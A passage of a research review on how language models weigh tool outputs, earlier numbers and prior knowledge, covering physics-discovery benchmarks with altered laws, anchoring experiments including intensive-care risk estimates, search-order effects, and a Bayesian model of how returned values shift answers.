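These results seem to contradict the arithmetic experiments, in which models adopted wrong numbers far more often from a code executor than from a user. One explanation is that the executor returned a finished answer, while the motion sensor returned 14 features for the model to interpret. In the sensor experiment, the user supplied the finished answer, such as "sitting". In both experiments, the models tended to follow the source that saved them from working out the answer themselves.

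Two earlier results fit this explanation because in both cases a tool had also given the model a finished answer. The agent copied a graph neural network's classes, and the models in *When Text and Numbers Disagree* followed a wrong forecast.

The explanation is still untested. The sensor experiment used small models that couldn't reason before answering, while the arithmetic experiment used mostly stronger ones on problems they could often solve themselves. A direct test would keep the models and the conflict the same but replace the 14 features with a line such as "detected activity: walking". If the models then followed the sensor data, developers could solve much of the problem by having an ordinary program classify the readings first. They would also need to watch for over-reliance, because the agent might repeat the program's mistakes.

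### Simulated worlds with different laws

Physics seems a promising subject for studying priors, because models' training data includes a great deal about how objects move. Researchers can simulate a world with different physical laws, let an agent experiment in it, and see whether its conclusions match the experimental data or the physics it learned in training.

Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 such worlds in *DiscoverPhysics*. In one, an attractive force periodically becomes repulsive, and in another, invisible particles exert a pull. The agent chooses where to place test particles and when to measure them, and the simulator returns their positions and velocities, with a little random noise in the positions. After at most 16 rounds, the agent submits an explanation of the law and a program that predicts new motion. The agent passes if the program predicts accurately and the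 explanation is good enough when another model grades it against guidelines written by people.

The researchers tested 11 models in May 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of single attempts, and GPT-5.5 passed 21.7%. With five attempts at each world, Claude Opus 4.7 passed half of the worlds at least once, GPT-5.5 passed 36.4%, and no other model passed more than 9.1%.

The failures had many causes and can't be explained simply by the agents relying on known physics, since the prompt had told them that the laws might differ from ours. The researchers analysed 50 runs in which the two best models' predictions on the 11 public worlds were too inaccurate to pass. The table shows where each run mainly went wrong.

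| Main problem | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning was right but the code was wrong | 8 | 8 |
| The agent saw the relevant data but drew the wrong conclusion | 10 | 5 |
| The agent met a contradiction and didn't act on it | 8 | 2 |
| The agent never considered the right kind of law | 3 | 5 |
| The agent never found the relevant pattern in the data | 1 | 0 |

Coding failures are the largest group, with 16 runs. For example, in a world with an ordinary inverse-square force, GPT-5.5 identified the right law in four of five runs. But its programs failed on a test in which a particle passes straight through the centre, where the formula gives an infinite force.

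Wiemann and colleagues label the eight runs in the fourth row as failures of "prior knowledge", which means only that the agent never considered the right idea. The label doesn't show that the agent's expectations caused the failure. An agent may fail to think of ten invisible particles because it favors textbook physics, or because the idea is hard to infer from the data.

Some runs in other rows look more like the effect of a prior expectation. In the world with invisible particles, Claude Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could produce, and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. In a world with three kinds of particle, it twice worked out from the data that particles pulled with different strengths, then discarded the result as overfitting, meaning a pattern that comes from noise. Here the agent had correct data and set them aside in favour of a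 simpler law. However, dismissing a real effect as noise was the main problem in only four of the 50 runs, and it isn't unreasonable to suspect noise when the data do contain some.

In other runs, the agent never collected data that contradicted its guess. Claude Opus 4.7 tried the world with the alternating force several times. In one run, it measured over long periods, saw the velocities oscillate and found the law. In another, it guessed a steady force from early measurements, then measured over even shorter periods, too short to reveal the alternation. It submitted the wrong law after using five of its 16 rounds. Either a strong prior or poor experimental design could have caused this mistake, and the run doesn't show which.

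The counts are only a rough guide. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the two models under study, classified the runs and had to give each a single main cause. In a second classification of the same 50 runs, it attributed 15 failures to not considering the right kind of law, compared with eight in the table. The analysis also leaves out runs with accurate predictions but a wrong explanation. In one such run, Qwen3.5-397B submitted the familiar inverse-square law for a world with an unusual long-range force, and its predictions were accurate enough to pass. The law fitted the measurements well, so the agent is very unlikely to have ignored them.

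### Exploring without an assignment

In *DiscoverPhysics*, the agents' stated task was to find a law. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would notice anything odd without being asked. Its framework, LongChang, puts an agent in a simulated room with balls and boxes, where it can push, throw and hold objects and build its own instruments. Its only instructions are to explore freely and report what it learns. Of the 15 scenes, one follows ordinary physics and each of the others has one altered law, such as heavier objects falling more slowly.

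In October 2026, the researchers ran 12 models three times in each scene, with up to 100 turns per run. A report counted as a discovery only if another model judged that it stated the whole law correctly and that experiments supported all its claims. GPT-6-Astra made discoveries in 16.7% of its runs in the altered scenes, and the other 11 models made none.

Claude Opus 5 scored zero even though it identified the right law in 16.7% of runs, because none of its reports passed the check on evidence. GPT-6-Astra's evidence passed in 97.6% of runs, but it stated the law correctly in only 19.0%. For instance, in a scene where red balls attract each other, it showed that the balls it tested did so, but not how the force depends on distance or whether it applies to every red ball.

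In two runs, one agent investigated an odd observation and the other didn't. In one scene, a constant force pushes a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object briefly pauses the force. GPT-6-Astra was holding a blue ball when it saw the red one start moving. It postponed its planned test, measured the delay and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and carried on with its plan. It also used only 10.9 turns per run on average, which left little time to investigate.

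With a limit of 500 turns, GPT-6-Astra still stopped after about 40 and made discoveries at about the same rate. Its discovery rate fell to 4.8% when it couldn't build instruments. When the researchers told it to look for altered laws and gave it a clue about each scene, the rate rose to 28.6%, or 12 discoveries in 42 runs compared with seven without this help. That difference could be due to chance. Even with the help, the model failed in most runs, so expecting ordinary physics can't have been the only obstacle.

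In the scene with ordinary physics, models made the opposite error. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports on it because they claimed altered laws that didn't exist or gave unsupported explanations. DeepSeek-Flash, for example, saw a ball roll further on a grey tile and decided that the tile had less friction. The ball was already moving when DeepSeek-Flash pushed it, which could explain the longer roll. Attachment to textbook physics alone doesn't explain the models' errors, because it should have helped them in this scene.

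### Altered equations and controlled priors

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark, alters well-known physics equations more directly. In each of its 324 tasks, which cover 12 areas of physics, the agent has to find the altered equation by running experiments. In some tasks the equation stands alone, while in others it is part of a larger system. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), which used the benchmark in November 2026, explains that the other equations in such a system are known.

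Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy fell steeply as the systems became more complex, and that small amounts of noise also lowered it substantially. Wiemann and colleagues report that the best models got about 30% of the complex tasks right, and that minimal noise halved performance. A bias toward the original laws doesn't readily explain either drop, since the simple, noise-free tasks also use altered laws.

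Giving the agents a code interpreter sometimes made the stronger models worse. Zheng and colleagues think these models stopped exploring too early and settled for an equation that fitted fairly well. Agents may also have trouble choosing among candidate laws. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, published in September 2026, reports that agents often came up with better laws than the ones they selected. Their priors may have influenced these choices.

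*PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) is a set of physics problems that lets researchers control how much prior knowledge an agent receives. They can isolate the effect of that knowledge by keeping the law and the available experiments the same and changing only what the agent is told. For an altered law of gravity, researchers could tell one agent that the variables are two masses and a distance, and show another only *x*, *y* and *z*. If the first agent did worse, its knowledge of physics would be the likely reason.

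## Experiments on the pull of numbers seen earlier

In an anchoring experiment, researchers also keep the question the same and change only the information around it, in this case a number that should not affect the answer. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) recounts the classic version, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974. Participants saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

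A simple index compares how far the estimates moved with how far apart the anchors were:

anchoring index = (estimate with high anchor − estimate with low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

The anchoring index is the difference between the estimates divided by the difference between the anchors, which here is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did.

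The index doesn't show how much each anchor moved the estimate. If people who saw no wheel had guessed 40%, the low anchor would have moved the estimate by 15 points and the high one by only 5. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, therefore asked models for an estimate both with and without first having them compare the quantity to a number. Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that high anchors moved the answers of Llama and Qwen models more than low ones did, and that anchors had less effect when a model was confident in its own answer, whether or not that answer was right.

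The results of anchoring experiments can depend heavily on their design. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) ran one anchoring test in 2,430 versions, varying the model, the question, the distance of the anchor, the way the prompt introduced it and the treatment of outliers. Different versions could lead to different conclusions about whether models anchor at all.

### Prompts that failed to remove the effect

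*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, December 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and found that anchors influenced some models more strongly than others. Prompting the models to reason step by step, work out general principles first, ignore the hint, or reflect on the answer was not enough to solve the problem. Showing the model both a high and a low anchor helped in part, perhaps because the two pulled in opposite directions, but an agent that has looked up only one old price has no second number to offset it.

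Those models are obsolete, and the later evidence on reasoning is mixed. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, found that anchoring was common but milder in larger models and in models trained to reason. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (October 2026) tested reasoning models from four families, and similar models that don't reason, on several biases, including anchoring. No family's reasoning model was less biased overall than its counterpart.

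### Probabilities instead of answers

Most of these experiments record only the answer a model writes, not how likely it was to write another. Valencia-Clavijo instead calculated the log-probability (the logarithm of the probability) that a model would give each whole-number answer from 0% to 100%, then rescaled the 101 probabilities to add up to 1. Averaging the answers, weighted by these probabilities, gave the model's expected answer. For example, if a model gave 20% a probability of 0.75 and 60% a probability of 0.25, its expected answer would be 30%.

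The study, from November 2025, tested six small open models on five questions about the UN, such as what percentage of its members are in the European Union. Each model answered each question with two pairs of anchors, 10 and 65 and another pair 55 points apart, which makes ten comparisons per model. The table gives the shift in the expected answer, in percentage points, when the high anchor replaced the low one.

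| Model | Average shift | Smallest and largest shift | Average index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 24.3 | 11.6 to 35.7 | 0.44 |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.4 | −5.9 to 53.3 | 0.41 |
| Falcon-RW-1B | 21.4 | 13.2 to 29.2 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2 | 10.6 | 3.6 to 13.4 | 0.19 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 7.4 | 4.3 to 10.6 | 0.13 |
| Phi-2 | 5.6 | 1.5 to 12.1 | 0.10 |

The expected answer rose in 58 of the 60 comparisons, and both exceptions were Llama's. With a high anchor, Llama's expected answer was always within six points of the anchor. On the EU question, where the true figure is 14%, its expected answer was 18% after an anchor of 10 and 64% after an anchor of 65. This looks more like repeating a number from the prompt than adjusting an estimate.

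Valencia-Clavijo also tried to measure how much the number contributed to the answers compared with the rest of the prompt. The study split the prompt into four parts (the scene, the comparison, the final question and the number) and ran all 16 combinations. It then calculated how much adding the number raised the log-probability of an answer, on average over the eight combinations of the other three parts. This average is called a Banzhaf value, after a method for measuring voting power.

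The Banzhaf values often disagreed with the shifts. GPT-Neo's expected answer rose with the high anchor in all ten comparisons, but the number's contribution fell in eight of them. A likely reason is that the study averaged the contributions over all 101 answers. If a high anchor raises the log-probability of the answer "60%" and lowers that of "10%" by the same amount, the average doesn't change, even though the estimate has moved. The study's score combining both measures ranks Phi-2 second for sensitivity to anchors, although its expected answer moved least. The shifts are therefore the better guide. They come from models far weaker than any that would run an agent today, and with only five questions, the estimated differences between models are rough.

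### When an earlier number is evidence

The numbers an agent has already seen are often relevant to its task, unlike a wheel of fortune's number in a question about the UN. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) gave models the probability implied by a prediction market and had them treat it as a baseline to evaluate. Their forecasts became better calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. A model that ignored every earlier number would lose this benefit.

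In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (November 2026), Jhang presented the same numbers to models either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as figures from a reliable source. The 50 questions had factual answers, and the anchors were the true value multiplied or divided by 1.5. With the random numbers, Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95 on a logarithmic version of the index, meaning that its estimates moved almost as far as the anchors did. gpt-oss-120b scored only 0.04, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had low scores. As Jhang points out, a model that knows the answer can reasonably ignore both anchors, so the low scores may partly reflect easy questions.

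Bayes' rule gives the shift that an earlier figure justifies. It is simplest in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds given the data and the earlier figure = odds given the data alone × *R*

Among cases with the same data, *R* is the probability of seeing that earlier figure if the event will happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event won't.

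Suppose a patient's measurements suggest a 30% risk of needing a ventilator, which is odds of 3 to 7. A doctor who examined the patient has written down 90%. Suppose also that, among patients with similar measurements, the doctor writes 90% four times as often for those who go on to need a ventilator as for those who don't. Then *R* is 4, the odds become 12 to 7, and the risk rises to 63%. If the 90% came from spinning a wheel, *R* is 1 and the risk stays at 30%. *R* is also 1 if someone calculated the 90% from the same measurements, because it adds no new information.

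### Risk estimates in intensive care

In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (October 2026), Zeng and Zhang studied earlier figures in a setting where those figures could plausibly matter. They tested models with the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later went on a ventilator. The models received measurements such as breathing rate and blood oxygen up to 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours after admission, and each time estimated the probability that the patient would need invasive ventilation within the next 24 hours.

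The researchers first compared estimates made with and without the model's own previous assessment. They tested eight models of 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and MedGemma families. Including the earlier assessment raised every model's average error, by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, it made 46.2% of estimates worse and 30.3% better. It also raised that model's estimates by 9.5 points on average, so some of the added error may come from a general upward shift rather than from staying close to the earlier figure.

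Zeng and Zhang then made up the previous assessment to test the effect of the number alone. They kept each patient's data the same, left the assessment's reasons blank, and set its stated risk to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. They ran this experiment only on Qwen3-8B, without visible reasoning, and got valid answers to all five versions of 4,574 records.

Each extra 10 points in the stated earlier risk raised the new estimate by 3.05 points on average. From the lowest stated risk to the highest, the estimate shifted by 26.18 points, an anchoring index of about 0.33. In 70.4% of records, the estimate never fell as the earlier figure rose. When the experiment was repeated with a second group of patients and a question about drugs that raise blood pressure, the shift was 24.48 points.

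The average error was 58.8 points when the earlier figure pointed the wrong way (90% for a patient who didn't need ventilation in that period, or 10% for one who did) and 32.6 points when it pointed the right way. The 26.2-point difference has to equal the shift between the two estimates, because the data are the same and only the earlier figure changes, so it isn't separate evidence of harm. The 58.8-point error is still alarming, because answering 50% for every patient would give an average error of only 50 points.

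Qwen3-8B did respond to new measurements in another experiment, where the researchers kept the earlier assessment fixed and changed the patient's breathing and oxygen readings. A strong worsening raised the estimate by 45.2 points on average, while an equally strong improvement lowered it by only 25.6. The imbalance remained for moderate and strong changes after the researchers allowed for how much room the estimate had to move in each direction. A mistakenly high estimate may therefore last longer than a mistakenly low one.

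Two changes to the prompt weakened the pull without improving the estimates. Asking the model to assess the current data before looking at the earlier assessment reduced the pull by 1.4 points but left the average error about the same. Warning the model that the earlier assessment could be wrong or outdated reduced the pull by 1.3 points but raised the average error by 0.4 points.

Zeng and Zhang also tried using a rule outside the model to choose between estimates made with and without the earlier assessment. The rule kept the estimate made with the assessment only if the patient's measurements had changed in the same direction as the assessment had moved the estimate. Otherwise, it used the estimate made without it. A version that required a net of at least two measurements to have changed in that direction kept 5.6% of the estimates influenced by the assessment. Of the kept estimates whose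 accuracy had changed, 46.9% were worse, compared with 60.4% without the rule. Even so, the average error was no lower than with the current data alone, so leaving out the earlier assessment would have worked about as well.

### How much of the shift was justified

The researchers paired every patient with all five earlier figures, so the figures contained no information about the patients and the correct shift was zero. But Qwen3-8B could not have inferred this from the prompt, which presented each figure as the model's own previous assessment. A fair test has to account for how informative such an assessment would be.

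If the earlier figure were a sound estimate of the risk before the current measurements, the model would have given it too little weight. A risk of 90% has 81 times the odds of a risk of 10%. Measurements that double the odds would change the two risks to about 95% and 18%, which are 77 points apart. To bring them within 26 points, the measurements would have to change the odds by a factor of about 25. Qwen3-8B evidently got far less information than that from the measurements. Without an earlier assessment, it rated patients who needed ventilation as higher risk than patients who didn't in only 54.5% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

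But the measurements weren't all new. The summary of the patient's current state covered the previous 24 hours, and the final assessment came 24 hours after admission, so the summary already included almost everything an earlier assessment would have been based on. A real previous assessment by the same model would have an *R* close to 1, and a shift of 26 points would largely count the same measurements twice.

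An unreliable model can sometimes improve its accuracy by averaging two of its own estimates, because some of their errors cancel. There is little evidence of that here, since real earlier assessments made Qwen3-8B's estimates worse more often than better. The shift therefore looks like anchoring, in that the model gave too much weight to its own earlier estimate.

The same shift could be reasonable if the figure came from another source. If the measurements alone gave a risk of 50%, an *R* of about 1.7 for the 90% figure and 1/1.7 for the 10% figure would be enough to justify a difference of 26 points. A doctor's examination could easily provide that much information. Whether the model should adjust its estimate depends on where the figure came from and what its author had seen, and the model can't tell either from the number alone.

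It is uncertain how far the result extends to stronger models. Qwen3-8B was also the model that followed random numbers almost completely in Jhang's experiment, while stronger models' answers hardly changed. But a strong model might have known the answers to those questions, whereas nobody knows in advance whether a patient will need a ventilator. Given Owusu and Feldman's finding about confidence, even a strong model could be more open to anchoring when it makes forecasts. Zeng and Zhang's comparison with real earlier assessments doesn't settle this, because it included no model above 32 billion parameters.

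### Old numbers from a tool

Zeng and Zhang put the earlier figure in the prompt, and Jhang switched tools off, so neither experiment shows what happens when an agent receives a stale price from a price service or retrieves last week's forecast before making a new one. Where the number comes from could matter, since models adopted far more wrong calculations from a code executor than from a user.

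Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, come closest to testing anchoring through a tool, although their anchor is a document rather than a number. In November 2026, they gave ten models a search tool and questions about invented people and events. The first page of results always contained one document that supported the right answer, one that supported a wrong answer, and one neutral document. They swapped the order of the two non-neutral documents. An agent could make three calls in total, each to search or open a document.

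In the nine models with a clear effect, putting the misleading document first raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 points (GLM-5) to 66.0 points (MiniMax M2.5). The increase was 26.0 points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers put the full text of all the relevant documents in the prompt, they detected an effect of order in only one model, Qwen3-Next. The models saw different amounts of evidence in the two versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a tool.

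Part of the effect comes from which documents the agents opened. When the misleading document came first, Claude Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in 43% of the 142 runs in which it did not open the correct document, and in none of the 58 runs in which it did. MiniMax M2.5's errors are harder to explain this way, because it gave the wrong answer in 66% of the 181 runs in which it opened the correct document. A stale price that appears first could likewise mislead an agent, either by ending its search early or by influencing an estimate it makes after seeing newer data.

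Other studies cover parts of the problem. In September 2026, *When Does Memory Help?* tested tool-using agents that retrieved records from a long-term memory. On the hardest tasks, one type of agent retrieved the latest correct value in 55 cases but acted on it in only 30. Stale records also did clear harm with one of the memory designs. These tests measure whether an agent uses the right record, and an agent can fail them even if no number pulled its estimate. In August 2026, *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* found that models grading text no longer judge it independently when they can see earlier scores. The models also saw other information about the previous evaluation, so the effect of the scores alone is unclear.

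A direct test seems feasible. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) compared how much the same text influenced the answer when placed in a user's message or in a tool return. The text expressed preferences, but researchers could replace it with an old price and ask for a forecast. They would also need to vary the price's age. For a heavily traded coin, a price from a minute ago is strong evidence about the price a minute from now, so a forecast close to it doesn't indicate anchoring. A price from a year ago is much weaker evidence once the agent has today's. Forecasts that moved just as far with the year-old price as with the recent one would be good evidence of anchoring.

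## A formal account of how a model weighs a returned number

Whether a model accepts a number depends on the number's source and on what the model would have answered without it. In September 2026, Kawada and Kellis proposed an equation that separates these two influences. They tested it on twelve open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families.

### From the prior to the answer

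The equation starts from the probability the model gives each possible answer when it sees only the question. Suppose the question is 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127, and the calculator returns 137. If the model's prior gives 127 a probability of 0.80 and 137 a probability of 0.05, the prior odds of 137 against 127 are 0.05 ÷ 0.80, or 1 to 16.

The returned number changes these odds in two ways. It changes how much the prior counts, which the equation expresses as a weight, 1 + *a*. It also adds a push towards the proposed value, called the tilt. In natural logarithms,

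log odds after the return = (1 + *a*) × log odds before the return + tilt

A weight of 1 keeps the model's original preference in full, and a weight of 0 erases it. The tilt applies only to the value the tool returned, so the balance among the other answers depends only on the weight.

In the example, the log odds before the return are −2.77. They are negative because the model assigns 127 a higher probability. A tilt of 2 would multiply the odds by about 7.4.

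| Weight | From the prior | From the tilt | Log odds after the return | Odds of 137 against 127 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.77 | +2 | −0.77 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | −1.11 | +2 | +0.89 | 2.4 |

The model keeps the right answer at a weight of 1 but gives the wrong value at 0.4, although the calculator's influence is the same in both cases. The answer changes at a weight of about 0.72.

### The weight that Bayes' rule gives

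Suppose the calculator is right with probability *r*, and that when it gets this problem wrong, it returns 137 with probability *k*. If the answer really is 137, the chance of seeing 137 is *r*. If the answer is 127, the chance is (1 − *r*) × *k*. Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier odds by the ratio of these two chances, so

log odds after the return = 1 × log odds before the return + ln[*r* ÷ ((1 − *r*) × *k*)]

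The weight on the model's own calculation is exactly 1, however reliable the calculator is. The calculator's reliability affects only the size of the tilt, which should be larger for a more reliable calculator.

Even a perfectly Bayesian model can accept a wrong number. If the calculator is right 99.9% of the time and returns 137 in one of every hundred errors on this problem, the tilt is about 11.5, and the odds of 137 rise to more than 6,000 to 1. A tilt of 2 would be right for a much worse calculator, such as one that is wrong more than half the time and returns 137 in a tenth of those cases.

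*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses a similar benchmark. It measures how far a model's log odds move as evidence arrives. For an ideal Bayesian, this movement depends only on the strength of the evidence, but if a model's weight isn't 1, it also depends on where the model started. In the example with a weight of 0.4, the log odds rise by 3.66, of which 2 comes from the calculator's result and 1.66 from the model discounting its own preference.

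### The measured weights

Kawada and Kellis measured the weight in nine of the models, using arithmetic problems. They concentrated on problems that a model got right in 10 to 90% of attempts, and showed the model one wrong value at a time. When the correct answer was 127, the wrong values were 128, 137, 138, 156, 157, 216 and 217. The value came either from the user, as in "I believe the answer is 137", or as the output of a tool call. The models had to reply with only the answer, and their built-in reasoning was switched off.

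For each wrong value, the researchers calculated how strongly the model preferred it to the right answer before and after seeing it. The weight is the slope of the line that relates the two preferences. The weight ranged from 0.20 to 0.65 across the nine models. The table gives separate weights for values from tools and from users, and shows how often the models adopted two kinds of wrong value.

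| Model | Weight, tool | Weight, user | Model's own typical error adopted (%) | Comparable error adopted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.51 | 94.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.35 | 0.65 | 99.2 | 66.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.44 | 0.85 | 99.3 | 62.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.00 | 0.60 | 93.9 | 55.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.42 | 0.61 | 65.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.11 | 0.30 | 98.5 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.11 | 0.33 | 99.0 | 88.7 |
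| Qwen3-14B | 0.22 | 0.45 | 95.7 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.33 | 0.44 | 97.1 | 66.3 |

All nine models discounted their own prior more when the value came from a tool than when it came from a user, and Gemma-4-E4B discarded its prior when the value came from a tool. The tilt was also larger for tools (16 to 36) than for users (7 to 27).

These tilts are so large that the weight often can't have determined the outcome. Even with the smallest tool tilt, the model in the example would favor 137 over 127 at any weight from 0 to 1. By Bayes' rule, that tilt would be justified for a calculator that makes one error in about 80,000 calls, if one in a hundred of those errors gives 137. The largest tilt would require an error rate of one in about 26 trillion calls. Excessive tilts may therefore explain at least as much of the over-reliance as low weights do.

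A weight below 1 can also be sensible if the model's prior is overconfident, because it discounts that prior. Where a model had a typical wrong answer, it gave that answer a higher probability than the right one on 77 to 96% of problems. The median gap ranged from a factor of about 18 to about 15,000, depending on the model.

Measurement error could also explain the low weights. Kawada and Kellis took the prior from the probability of one exact line of text, and that probability agreed only moderately with how often the model gave each value in 48 sampled answers. Noise in the measured prior would flatten the slope, so the true weights may be closer to 1. The noise is unlikely to explain the difference between tools and users, because they used the same prior for both.

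### Errors the model might have made itself

A model is more likely to accept a wrong value if it was already inclined to give that answer. In the example, suppose the prior probability of 138 is 0.001. With a weight of 0.4 and a tilt of 2, if the calculator returned 138, the odds of 138 against 127 would be about 0.5, so the model would keep 127. If the same calculator returned 137, the odds of 137 against 127 would be 2.4, so the model would switch to 137, although the two errors are almost the same size.

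The last two columns of the table show this effect. For each problem, Kawada and Kellis took the wrong answer that the model gave most often in its samples and compared it with wrong values that the model had never given. The two kinds of error were about the same size and were alike in whether their last digit matched the right answer's. Gemma-4-31B resisted most of the errors it had never made but adopted its most common error about ten times as often. Qwen3-4B adopted nearly every error of both kinds, which left little room for a difference.

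Favouring a familiar error isn't irrational in itself. With a weight of 1, the odds for 137 would be 50 times those for 138. With a weight of 0.4, they are only about 5 times as high, and with a weight of 0 there would be no difference. But agreement between a model and a tool is weak evidence when both tend to make the same mistake. For example, when a code executor runs the model's own faulty code, the returned number may contain an error to which the model assigns a high probability. Tests that corrupt results at random would miss this problem.

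The same kind of error can also help on some problems and do harm on others. On problems that a model could hardly ever solve alone, showing it a value that was off by one raised its accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%. On problems where its accuracy alone was 76.3%, an off-by-one value lowered it to 22.4%. The improvement may have occurred because the tilt toward the returned value also made nearby values more likely, including the right answer.

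Kawada and Kellis calculate how reliable a source must be before consulting it helps:

required reliability = (accuracy alone − accuracy with a wrong value) ÷ (accuracy with a correct value − accuracy with a wrong value)

The same break-even calculation gave a failure limit of about 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and its corrupted calculator. In all nine models, the required reliability for values that were off by one ranged from below zero on hard problems to at least 0.68 on easier ones, so no single level of trust in a tool can suit every problem.

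### Generating, checking and using an answer

Three abilities are easy to confuse: solving a problem, judging whether a proposed answer is right, and acting on that judgment. Kawada and Kellis tested them in separate conversations about the same problems. Their theory treats the model's judgment as one part of the tilt:

contribution of the check = gain × log odds the model gives to the proposed answer being right

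The gain measures how much the model's judgment of a returned number affects its final answer. If the gain is zero, a model can judge returned numbers very accurately and still use every one it judges to be wrong.

On arithmetic, the gain was usually between 0.08 and 0.57, so the models' judgments had some effect. Llama-3.1-70B was an exception. Its gain was 0.32 when a user supplied the value but indistinguishable from zero when the same value came from a tool. Yet when asked to judge values without working, it rated the correct answer above a wrong one in about 93% of comparisons.

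The most striking results come from propositional constraints. Each problem lists conditions on 8 to 14 true-or-false variables and asks for values that satisfy them all. One condition might be "not x2, or not x4, or x8", which fails if x2 and x4 are true and x8 is false. Finding values that work can be hard, but checking a proposed set only requires going through the conditions one at a time.

Each of the twelve models adopted 93 to 100% of the proposed sets that broke at least one condition. In separate conversations, where they could write out their working, eleven of them rejected 90 to 100% of a sample of these sets, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. The models then adopted 93 to 100% of the sets they had rejected, and Qwen3-32B, which had rejected the whole sample, adopted all of it.

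This doesn't show that the models ignored a verdict they had reached, because they never saw their own rejection when they answered, and they had to answer without writing out any working. When they also had to judge a whole set without working, ten of the twelve did no better than chance. The instructions also required a complete set of values, so a model that noticed the fault but couldn't find a solution had no approved way to decline. The longer check included only faulty sets, so a model that rejected everything would have got full marks.

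Problems about heat give better evidence, because the researchers also tested whether the models accepted correct answers. In one example, two bodies with the same heat capacity, at 164°C and 165°C, exchange heat until their temperatures match. The right answer is that one releases 50 joules and the other absorbs them. A wrong answer of 37.5 joules still balances the heat released and absorbed, but leaves the temperatures unequal. With working, Qwen3-14B accepted 91% of correct answers and rejected nearly all the wrong ones, yet it adopted 97.5% of the wrong answers it had rejected. Gemma-4-31B judged virtually all the answers correctly and adopted 59.7% of the wrong ones it had rejected.

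The highest rate in the scientific tasks, 99.4%, is much less informative. It comes from Llama-3.1-70B on a DNA task in which the model accepted only 50% of correct answers and rejected only 40% of wrong ones, so its rejection of an answer is no reason to discard it.

In some of the scientific tasks, the models could also write out their working while using a proposed answer. Ten of the twelve barely did so, with medians of at most 33 tokens of a possible 4,096. Gemma-4-31B wrote more. On electrical circuits, it adopted 93% of wrong answers when it had to reply at once. When it could write out its working, it adopted 45% in the third of its replies with the least working and 21% in the third with the most. The researchers didn't control how much working it wrote, so this isn't a clean experiment, but it suggests that much of the gap between checking and using arises because models never start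 the check.

### Tests inside the network

A model processes text in a stack of layers, each with an internal state for every token. Kawada and Kellis changed these states to find out how a returned number reaches the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced the state at the shown number with the state from a run that showed a different number. Replacing it in the lower layers strongly changed the model's preference. Near the top, replacing it had little effect, and changing the state at the answer's position mattered more. The two effects crossed 79% of the way up the stack in Llama-3.1-8B and 81% of the way up in Qwen3-8B.

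They also blocked Llama's attention to the shown number in layers 20 to 28 of its 32. When that number was the model's own typical error, the number's log-probability moved about 60% of the way back to its value with no number in the prompt. Blocking attention to random parts of the question had almost no effect. This supports the equation's central idea that a returned number adds to the model's prior without replacing it.

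Another experiment tested whether a model can encode useful evidence, in this case whether a proposed value has the right last digit, without using it. A simple classifier could recover this from the internal states of both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and slightly better from Llama's. Pushing the states in the corresponding direction raised Gemma's acceptance of proposed values from 37% to 53% but hardly changed Llama's, so Llama apparently encoded the information without using it. The contrast depends heavily on this one Gemma model, because acceptance moved by less than three percentage points in the other four models tested.

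The researchers then asked Llama whether the shown value was correct, both before and after it answered each of 60 problems. Beforehand, it called the value correct on 58. When the researchers replaced its internal state with one from a run that hadn't adopted the value, acceptance fell from 46.7% to zero, and Llama afterwards called the value incorrect on all 60. Its opinion beforehand was the same with or without the replacement. In this test, then, Llama's stated opinion followed its answer and didn't guide it.

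Kawada and Kellis go further and argue that the state controlling the decision lies outside the part that the model can put into words. In Llama, swapping only the part that their method could translate into words changed nothing, while swapping the rest had the full effect. But when they divided the state by a different method, both parts had large effects, so this conclusion depends on which method is used.

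### What the theory can explain

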